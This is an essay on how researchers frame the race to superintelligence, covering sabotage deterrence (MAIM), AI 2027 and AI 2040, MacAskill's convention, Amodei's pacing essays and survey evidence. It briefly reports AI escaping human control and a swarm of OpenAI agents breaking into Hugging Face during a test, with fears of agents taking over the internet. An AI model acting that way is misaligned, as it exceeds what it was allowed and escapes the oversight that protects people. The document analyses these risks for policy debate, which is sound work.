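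In a related objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, because giving up its program loses it roughly as much as having a rival wreck it. In the example, if wasted effort counted for 0 points instead of 20, the state would be indifferent between trying and stopping only if sabotage were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state has to spend money on protection, may choose less alarming research methods, and reveals its intentions if it refuses every offer to talk.

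Other critics doubt that states could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines for triggering sabotage are unclear and hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how poorly rivals can see each other's progress. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also lists the problems of working out who carried out an attack and whether the victim could retaliate.

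Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer on retaliation. MAD works by threatening revenge, but MAIM works by stopping the project beforehand, so it can deter a state that never learns who attacked it. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

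Their answer on visibility is weaker. They propose "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning AI research that runs entirely without people, as opposed to research that AI assists. David Abecassis objected that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months to years. But if Davidson is right about software, a rival might not know the process had started. AI may also move gradually from assisting research to running it, so a rival might see steady acceleration but no obvious moment to intervene.

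Hendrycks and Khoja say that many complaints about MAIM are really about races to superintelligence. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any such race dangerous, and that a government might attack a rival's project even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. This is a fair point, but a published doctrine can still make preparations for sabotage look normal, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect and welcome a change in norms that makes sabotage easier to justify. Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether the paper predicts sabotage or recommends it. Futerman made a similar complaint about "Situational Awareness".

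Some RAND researchers have looked for less threatening ways to keep the peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Neither proposal makes sense without discussing the belief in a decisive prize. This gives some support to those who defend speaking openly about that belief, since even people who want governments to stop acting on it have to explain what it is.

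### What the writers of "AI 2027" say about racing

More than a million people read "AI 2027" in its first few weeks, including Vice President JD Vance, so it is a natural target for the charge of feeding a race. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that part of the motivation was "to sort of wake up the world". "AI 2027" says in a footnote that it is not meant as a self-fulfilling prophecy and that its writers hope the events it describes won't happen.

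Sun asked Kokotajlo about two other kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which engineers might copy what they read in science fiction, or an AI model might learn from "AI 2027" that AI systems are supposed to take over. On the second, Kokotajlo replied that a company whose AI becomes dangerous because of stories in its training data is building AI the wrong way and would probably fail for some other reason. That reply doesn't apply to governments, since in a trust dilemma even a sensible government can start racing because of what it has read about its rival.

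Kokotajlo also worried that readers would mistake a best guess for a confident prediction. He said that events were extremely unlikely to follow the scenario exactly, and that he hoped other people would write competing ones. A contest for such scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Readers who know only one vivid story about a race may well think a race is more certain than the story's authors do.

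The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down at the last minute to make AI safe. Kokotajlo doesn't recommend either ending, and Rodriguez's summary calls the second a "terrifying path". In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published its own plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and that AI companies would be open about nearly everything except the models. When asked about the political obstacles, Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

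The plan is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't want a race, but it can't show how their scenario affected its readers. According to Frazier's interview with Hendrycks, Vance made clear at a summit in Paris that the United States was racing ahead. That was before "AI 2027" came out, so his support for racing can't have started with the scenario, though reading it doesn't seem to have produced a slowdown either.

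### Speaking compared with silence

The disagreement comes down largely to three quantities. Let *q* be the chance that officials would reach the idea of a decisive prize without the researchers. Let *G* be the gain if researchers help shape an idea that officials would have had anyway, and *R* the added risk from racing if researchers introduce an idea that officials would otherwise have missed. Speaking is better than silence if

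*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *R*.

The numbers below are invented, with *G* and *R* in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Situation | *q* | *G* | *R* | Expected gain | Expected harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials would probably get there anyway | 80% | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Speak |
| They are less likely to get there | 60% | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Stay silent |
| They mostly ignore the warning | 80% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Stay silent |
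| Researchers describe a shared danger instead | 60% | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Speak |
| Nearly everyone has heard the idea | 98% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.1 | Speak |

With *G* at 2 and *R* at 5, speaking is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 71%. If officials mostly ignore the warning, so that *G* is only 0.5, *q* has to be above 91%. The fourth row illustrates Futerman's point. A different description lowers *R* and makes speaking worthwhile even though officials are less likely to reach the idea by themselves. If the researchers' support only makes the hawks more persuasive, *G* is negative and speaking does harm whatever *q* is.

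The formula leaves out the benefit that MacAskill and Moorhouse care about most, which is that officials can prepare for a real prize only if they have heard of it. If preparation reduced the risk by 3 points, the net harm of introducing the idea would fall from 5 points to 2, and the answer in the first row would change at 50% instead of 71%.

A single paper may have little influence, but this doesn't change how its benefits compare with its harms, because low influence reduces both.

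The date matters much more, because describing AGI as a decisive prize could have been a mistake in 2014 and still be worth repeating today. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, *q* was probably much lower than it is today. For an American audience it is now close to 1, so the value of repeating the description depends on whether researchers can still improve what officials do with the idea.

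The answer may also differ between countries. Most of China's influential policy advisers reportedly don't expect AGI soon, so *q* is probably lower in Beijing than in Washington. That makes it riskier to persuade Chinese leaders that AGI is a decisive prize, as MAIM would require. The *Qiushi* essay shows that a Chinese audience can be warned of the danger without being told that somebody will win.

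## Ways to convey the stakes without a single winner

An adviser with one sentence to warn a minister about superintelligence might describe a race: "Superintelligence could arrive within five years, and the first country to build it could dominate all the others." The minister will probably ask how to get there first. The second half of the sentence prompts that question, not the five-year forecast, so the adviser could change the second half and still convey that the stakes are enormous.

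| Framing | The rewritten sentence | Who is in danger | What the minister might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the only winner | Superintelligence could arrive within five years, and whoever builds it will probably lose control of it. | Everyone, including the builder | Seek a ban that each side can check |
| General-purpose technology | However much AI improves in five years, a country will benefit only as fast as its people learn to use it. | Slow adopters, and people hurt by careless use | Train workers and regulate particular uses |
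| Shared gains | Superintelligence could arrive within five years and make every country so rich that fighting over the shares would be foolish. | Everyone who would lose from a conflict | Agree on the shares in advance |
| Joint rules | Superintelligence could arrive within five years, and governments would then have months to settle questions that usually take decades. | Everyone who would live under rushed decisions | Agree now on when to pause and who decides |

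These sentences make different claims, so they aren't interchangeable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement. People in the dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether its owners could control it. People in the replacement camp expect AI to do much of the work people do now, but they don't expect it to let one country defeat all the others or to cause human extinction. A researcher who thinks owners could control a superintelligence can't honestly write the first sentence in the table, even if it would be useful.

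### AI as the only winner

Katja Grace's well-known 2023 TIME essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, argues that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint because somebody else might.

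The same year, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in Foreign Policy, under the headline *AI Is Winning the AI Race*, that staying ahead of China isn't enough to count as success. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Anyone" includes the reader's own government, so in their view beating China to superintelligence would gain the United States nothing.

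If they are right, the sensible remedy is not to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how a ban might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in a training run, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to check for cheating. People could keep using today's AI. The United States would give up its technological lead, and everyone would go without some benefits of better AI.

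*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) offers a milder version, pointing out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

This framing weakens the main reason to race, which is the value of winning. It also has the clearest gap, because it leaves out the possibility that someone keeps control of a superintelligence and uses it to rule. A government that worried only about runaway AI might willingly give a small, careful group control of the technology, which is what people who worry about coups want to prevent.

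An official can also turn the warning about superintelligence back into an argument for racing, by saying that if it is deadly unless its builder is careful, the careful country should build it first. Grace anticipated this argument with the example of a person on the ice who expects to sprint more carefully than the next person. The founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic reasoned in much the same way about their competitors. Only the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence rules out this argument, and that is much harder to prove than the claim that it would be dangerous.

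Enforcing the ban also brings back some of the security thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to be willing to destroy a data center that violates it. That may be necessary if the danger is as great as they think, but it means protecting humanity could require spies and bombers, as protecting a nation does.

Alarming language can also alienate its audience. Dario Amodei thinks that some of the least sensible voices dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction, and that a backlash was inevitable. He has an interest in that account because he runs a company that a ban would stop. But Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax suggests there has been a backlash, whatever caused it.

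### A technology that pays off through use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI development has no finish line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their sweeping effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step usually takes decades.

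In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, rather than by dominating the newest industry. For example, Germany excelled in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain largely because it spread machine tools and the skills to use them throughout its economy.

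Having the best model may matter less than it seems. Suppose one country's AI makes firms that use it 40% more productive, but only a fifth of the country's firms use it. Another country's AI raises productivity by only 30%, but three-fifths of firms there use it. If all the firms are the same size, the first economy gains 8% and the second gains 18%.

On this view, the people at risk are those who would be hurt by bad or careless uses of AI, along with countries that adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulating particular uses and building a society that can recover from accidents and attacks. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted actors because they think this would make everyone more vulnerable.

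China's AI+ plan already describes AI in roughly this way, and so does much of Trump's 2025 action plan. But the American plan also treats adoption as a race, and cites the contest for the largest AI ecosystem as a reason to remove regulations. A race for customers is much less dangerous than a race for dominance, since it gives neither country a reason to bomb the other's data centers, but it can still weaken safety rules.

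The framing leaves out the possibility of an intelligence explosion, an omission that the events of 2026 have made serious. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. An AI laboratory can adopt its own tools almost immediately, so slow adoption, the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, constrains AI least in the industry where a feedback loop would start.

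Their argument still works well for armies, factories and hospitals, which can't reorganize themselves in five months. But telling a minister that AI is normal in order to discourage racing would be a mistake. If laboratories then announced that AI was improving itself, the minister would have no plan and a good reason to distrust the adviser.

### Gains too large to fight over

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could bring enormous power and wealth, and sees this as a reason for peace. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that when there is vastly more to go around, getting a bigger share matters less than making sure the gains arrive. (A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to divide resources in advance depends on the same idea.

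The larger the gains from AI, the better a country's odds of winning must be before fighting for all of them makes sense. Suppose two equally rich countries value every doubling of their wealth equally, and a country that fights and loses ends up where it started. If AI doubles the world's output, each country gets one doubling by sharing peacefully and two by taking everything, so fighting is worthwhile with more than a 50% chance of winning. If AI multiplies output by 1,000, sharing brings each country about ten doublings and total victory about eleven. A country would then need a 91% chance of winning before fighting made sense, even if the fighting did no damage.

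Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) makes a similar appeal to people who want AI to advance quickly. The blog's writer, who contributed to the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that if powerful AI is near, "there's a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". Under a careful slowdown, an economist who hopes for double-digit growth could get triple-digit growth, and a cure for cancer could arrive in 2035 instead of 2050.

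The danger in this framing is conflict, and the remedy is a credible promise to share. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal, this remedy is weakest when a government cares more about security than wealth. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this problem. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years, and America "could easily crush its rival". Astral Codex Ten proposes confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

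"Situational Awareness" puts the same forecast to the opposite use. Aschenbrenner also expected an economic explosion, but he wrote that within a decade at most, the leaders' economies "would trounce those behind", and concluded that America had to lead. Writing about shared abundance therefore helps only if readers also believe the abundance will be shared, because a government that doubts this will mainly see how much there is to win.

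### Rules for a period of fast progress

A writer can also present speed as the threat, since governments make bad decisions when they have no time. GovAI does this in a warning to heads of government, as dramatic as anything in Bostrom, that an intelligence explosion would create urgent problems of oversight, control and governance.

William MacAskill's proposal for a global convention, listed under January 2026 in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, sets out a procedure for addressing this concern. Experts would first define a threshold for the start of the intelligence explosion, guided by AI tests, investment figures and economic data. A panel would decide when AI had crossed it. The United States would promise in advance that, once this happened, it would pause frontier development for one month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably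 paused too and didn't steal American models.

The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules today, including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and protecting democracy once soldiers and police are machines.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that no country is yet far stronger than the rest, so threats such as refusing to supply essential equipment still work. He also wants it to come late enough that politicians can see what is happening and AI can help them think. Declaring that AI had crossed the threshold would turn a gradual process into a distinct event that people can prepare for. A country more than a month ahead could pause without losing its lead.

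That last advantage could also turn the convention into an argument for racing. If the pause is safe only for a country with a comfortable lead, an official can argue that the country must build that lead first. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so the proposal would soften American dominance rather than prevent it. He admits that a country about to become all-powerful might ignore whatever it signed. The plan would also do little good if takeoff lasted only days or weeks. He presented it as work in progress that he didn't plan to develop further.

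In July, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a far more detailed slowdown plan, *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, called Plan A, as a story. The two threats it names are AI escaping human control and a tiny group ending up in charge of the only superintelligences. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

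The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move the chips into licensed data centers that each side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret program with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two countries use that time to raise the limit on AI's abilities together, stop for several years at the level of the best human minds, and work on safety.

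In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level. Its central mechanism is to let everyone see anything an AI researcher can see, so that governments could spot a frightening experiment and negotiate a ban on it. This is the opposite of the secrecy that critics of the race expect. Each side could also destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so, an arrangement related to deterrence by sabotage.

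The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal, because it has almost no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, American regulators want to ban a new kind of AI that learns on the job, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The president and Xi bargain, threaten and yell until Xi gives in. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but governments would have to rely on quarreling experts to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also destroy its rival's chips to gain some unrelated advantage.

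The same critic expects that China may see no need for such an intrusive agreement. The United States has a lead of perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this would significantly undermine the argument for why it would want a deal. (It would also make the United States more interested in one.)

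Critics want researchers to stop spreading the belief that falling slightly behind could be disastrous, but Plan A partly depends on it, because China has a strong reason to sign only if it holds that belief. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes the same point about Washington, arguing that a politician who doesn't believe in a race to superintelligence has no reason to connect AI with China, and one who does might simply take over the AI companies.

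This is the easiest of the joint proposals to turn back into race talk, because it requires describing the race first. If negotiations fail, both governments will have learned why a small lead might be decisive and where all the chips are. Its defenders can reply that the leading laboratories already talk this way, so the proposal adds little harm, though this is more convincing for Washington than for Beijing.

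### Amodei asks for a slower race

Dario Amodei's essays describe both a shared danger and a contest between democracies and autocracies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he recommended an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny its rivals the necessary chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped opposing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his hope that democracies might turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

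That is still a race, though with a coalition as the winner. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China will jump ahead if American laws slow AI down "absolutely correct", but he also worried that it would block measures against real dangers. In a paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of AI development, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

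Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

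According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise those projects might pull ahead and be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

That limit is tight by Amodei's own figures. In a passage from his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Democracies acting alone could therefore slow down for a year at most, which is the bottom of the range he wants. They would have more time if China slowed down too, or if they extended their lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that the company's favorable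 scenario for 2028 has a lead of 12 to 24 months, which American policymakers would secure by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. A lead that long would allow the whole slowdown, but securing it is also a strategy for winning the race.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supports both slowing AI development and competing with authoritarian states. Amodei proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But he rejects stopping altogether, wants to keep export controls, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

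This position is coherent but communicates poorly, because a reader can accept one half and ignore the other. Within days of the September essay, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the other side that Anthropic was currently winning the commercial race and that companies shouldn't set its pace. A week later, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed this but asked for practical solutions.

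Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, better cyber defenses or more factories that use AI. A lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, it lasts, and the other side can't counter it. Bauschard calls the step from a Chinese lead to military domination "an incomplete link chain".

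Bauschard also sees a contradiction: Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but treats it as an obedient weapon in China's hands. This is partly unfair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, and discusses domination only for the case where they avoid that. The criticism works better against Amodei's confidence in his own side. In the same passage, he writes that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

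Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard warns that a large American lead could provoke an attack. Amodei sees the lead as time to work on safety, but Chinese leaders might see it as a sign that their time to act is running out.

Bauschard's questions suggest that officials could improve race talk, without abandoning it, by naming specific dangers. If an official warns that China could soon disable American power stations with AI, engineers can work on better defenses, whereas the danger in a warning that China could soon lead in AI can be removed only by a bigger American lead. This approach is less useful against an intelligence explosion, where the worry is that a general lead could quickly produce advantages nobody can list beforehand.

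### What surveys have measured

Very little evidence shows which of these framings would change what people support. The closest experiment is in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or none of these. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

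Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns about an arms race also has to explain the trade-offs between policies. People don't necessarily see military investment and cooperation as alternatives, so a message that increases their support for cooperation may not reduce their support for military spending. Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls might appeal to people who support both investment and cooperation.

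None of the messages described AGI as a decisive prize, and the survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released. The groups were also fairly small. With about 500 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change in support from 50% to 59%, but it would usually miss a change of a few points. Detecting a five-point difference between the race sentence and each of the four rewritten ones would take roughly 7,800 people in total.

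Such an experiment would cost little compared with almost anything else in AI policy. But it would measure how voters respond, and export controls and treaties are decided by a few hundred officials with advisers, careers and classified briefings. Researchers could test the sentences on congressional staff or in war games where players must decide how to respond after a rival refuses to cooperate.
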